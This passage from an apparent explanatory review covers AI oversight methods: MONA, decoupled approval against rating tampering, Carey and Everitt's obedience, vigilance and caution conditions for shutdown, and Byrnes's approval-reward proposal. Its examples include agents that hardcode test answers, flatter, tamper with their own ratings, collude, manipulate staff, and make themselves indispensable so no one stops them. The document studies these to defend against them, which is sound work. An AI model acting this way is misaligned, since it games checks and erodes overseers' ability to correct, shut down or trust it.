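An agent trained this way can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat expectations with a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder but that turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They prove that MONA finds the best strategy if the approval is a perfect forecast. They also prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point onward, the agent does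 at least as well as that expert. They expect some loss of performance in practice, and they advised against using MONA on 2025 systems, whose misbehaviour people could usually detect and correct.

MONA does not discourage harms that need only one step, such as the programming agent writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, flattery, or a plan that persuades the staff with a false claim. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for people to judge accurately. Even then, MONA does not prevent harmful combinations of steps that people approve separately. If the hospital's staff would approve switching off the archive on Monday and deleting the originals on Thursday, MONA rewards both steps.

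The evidence is also limited. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, and neither used approval from real people. In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents explored several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the experiment could not show whether MONA helps. A follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), returns to the grid world and explains why the method needs both of its parts. An agent that optimises one step at a time can still find, by chance, a trick that is rewarded immediately, and an agent that plans many steps ahead can influence the approval itself.

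### Decoupled approval

Even an agent that plans only one step ahead will tamper with its ratings if a single action is enough to do so. Uesato and colleagues' decoupled approval method addresses this case. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks for feedback on the second. Training makes the second action more or less likely according to that feedback.

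Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating the system records. The agent currently does each half the time.

| | Recorded rating for working | Recorded rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action the agent took | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Feedback on a separately drawn action, on average | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

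In the first row, tampering gets a much higher rating than working because it inflates its own rating. In the second, the agent tampers half the time whichever action is being rated, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Working still rates 1 higher, which is the true difference. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if tampering adds the same amount to every action's rating, it has no effect on the average direction of training.

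The method was tested in a world with apples and movable blocks. The table gives the results for one family of learning algorithms, apart from the agents trained on scores instead of approval.

| What the agent trained on | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| The stored score | 78% | 1.0 |
| The stored score, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
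| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| A score that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval and optimising one step at a time. Such an agent never detoured to reach the blocks, but it moved them if it passed them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. A second family of algorithms showed the same pattern less clearly, with tampering falling from 26% to 12%. Neither design needed a detector, and the simulated overseer did not try to penalise tampering.

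That overseer was a program trained on the true scores, so its ratings were far more accurate than a person's would be. People would also find the questions harder, because they would have to imagine the results of actions the agent did not take.

The proof fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", Uesato and colleagues' term for actions that raise only their own ratings. In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the question is about tampering. Tampering's average recorded rating is then 5, while working still gets 1, so training encourages tampering. If the agent initially tampered less than 10% of the time, working would keep the higher average. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method can still work if such actions are rare enough.

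Persuasion often favors one particular plan. A soothing message may make the hospital's staff more lenient about every plan, and decoupling can handle that. But it can't handle a year of one-sided reports on storage costs, which raises the ratings of one plan in particular. Such reports also aren't rare if the agent already sends them every week.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

The methods so far try to give an AI less reason to game its judges. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead ask how an AI and its overseer have to behave for the person to be better off, whatever the AI's reasons. In their model, the AI acts, a person decides whether to tell it to shut down, and the AI responds. The outcome has a value to the person, with 0 as the neutral level. Three conditions together guarantee that the average value is at least 0:

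- **Obedience**: if the person asks the AI to shut down, it shuts down completely, including any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance**: the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given the information they have, the expected value of letting the AI continue is lower than that of stopping it.
- **Caution**: shutting the AI down would leave the person with an expected value of at least 0.

The proof sorts situations by what the person knows. Where stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant person asks for a shutdown and an obedient AI complies, so the person gets the value of stopping. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Therefore

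average value ≥ average value of stopping ≥ 0

where the second inequality is the caution condition. Unlike the off-switch theorem, this result doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

An invented example shows why all three conditions are necessary. Suppose that in 60% of cases there is a second copy of the old scans, and deleting the originals is worth 10. In the other 40% there is no copy, and deletion is worth −20. The staff can see whether there is a copy. Stopping the agent is normally worth 0.

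| Case | What happens | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | The staff stop every harmful deletion | 6.0 |
| No obedience | The agent ignores them and always deletes | −2.0 |
| No vigilance | A judge with the error rates of Anthropic's testers misses most harmful deletions | −1.1 |
| No caution | The agent has made itself indispensable, so that stopping it is worth −30 | −2.0 |

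In the last case, the staff are vigilant and the agent would obey them, but they never tell it to stop because losing the agent would be worse than a harmful deletion. For instance, the agent might have moved the only index of the hospital's scans onto its own system.

Vigilance resembles a hit rate of 100%, but it concerns what a person can know. Vigilance also doesn't limit false alarms, so a person who always asks for a shutdown is vigilant. The guarantee then holds but is of little use, because the AI never does anything.

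The condition is still hard to meet, because its expected value is the true average over all the situations that look the same to the person. Suppose harmless plans are worth 10 and harmful ones −50, and the agent describes both in the same reassuring words. If more than one plan in six is harmful, a vigilant person has to reject every plan with this description. To be useful, the agent would have to provide better information. None of the groups in the experiments on permission prompts and agent oversight came close to this standard, even when the danger was visible on the screen.

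Carey and Everitt also show that the conditions allow some manipulation. An AI would violate them by deceiving or threatening people to avoid a necessary shutdown. But if it cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, a vigilant person would let it continue, because the cure outweighs the manipulation. It could also influence people's moods, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown. The guarantee covers only the overall balance of benefit and harm, so the hospital can't use it to determine whether any particular objection was freely formed.

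Developers still need a training method that meets these conditions. Utility indifference, an earlier approach, gives the AI a compensating reward when people shut it down, so that it gains nothing by influencing their decision. But the AI then also has no reason to keep the off switch working or to make sure that people are well informed. A later version prepares the AI to follow an instruction either to shut down or to continue, but still gives it no reason to inform people properly. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that directly targets vigilance and caution, and note that its usefulness depends on whether developers can find workable approximations of both.

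### An AI that values approval as people do

Many people would refuse to win a friend's respect by deceiving that friend, even if they were sure of getting away with it. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, suggests that this could help designers build something like Christiano's agent. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's plan for training such agents, which Byrnes thinks would not work very well.)

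In Byrnes's example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could get it with a clever lie. But when Alex considers lying, he imagines how Hugh would feel about the plan, and the thought is unpleasant. He also enjoys thinking of himself as honest. Byrnes attributes these feelings to "approval reward", a hypothetical part of the brain's built-in reward system that responds to other people's approval, whether real or imagined.

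It is important that Alex consults Hugh as he is now. The same is true in the hospital example, where staff come to favour deleting the old scans after a year of one-sided reports. An agent that checks its whole plan, including the reports, against the judgement of today's staff would expect them to hate the plan.

Byrnes acknowledges that this has limits. People can't inspect an AI's plans as fast as it forms them, since even one person considers millions of plans a year, so the AI needs a learned substitute for its overseer. Nobody knows what happens when the substitute's judgement differs from the real person's. The substitute also lacks any knowledge the overseer lacks, so it can't evaluate a plan that relies on physics the overseer has never heard of. And Alex may lie anyway if he has a strong enough reason. Byrnes offers the comparison as a clue to how such motives could work, and says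 he has no plan for making an AI safe.

He has also considered that people may stay honest partly because they might be caught. If so, this motive could weaken in an AI so much more capable than its judges that they had no realistic chance of catching it. He thinks some people would still take pride in their honesty even with that much power over others, but that designers could not count on an AI developing the same pride automatically.

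A commenter on the essay adds that if the approval an AI imagines drifts away from what is actually good, nothing in the AI's own thinking will correct it. The hospital could compare the imagined verdicts with real ones from its staff, but if the AI then trains on the differences, it can learn to satisfy those staff in particular. The hospital would therefore have to keep some of the comparisons out of the AI's training.
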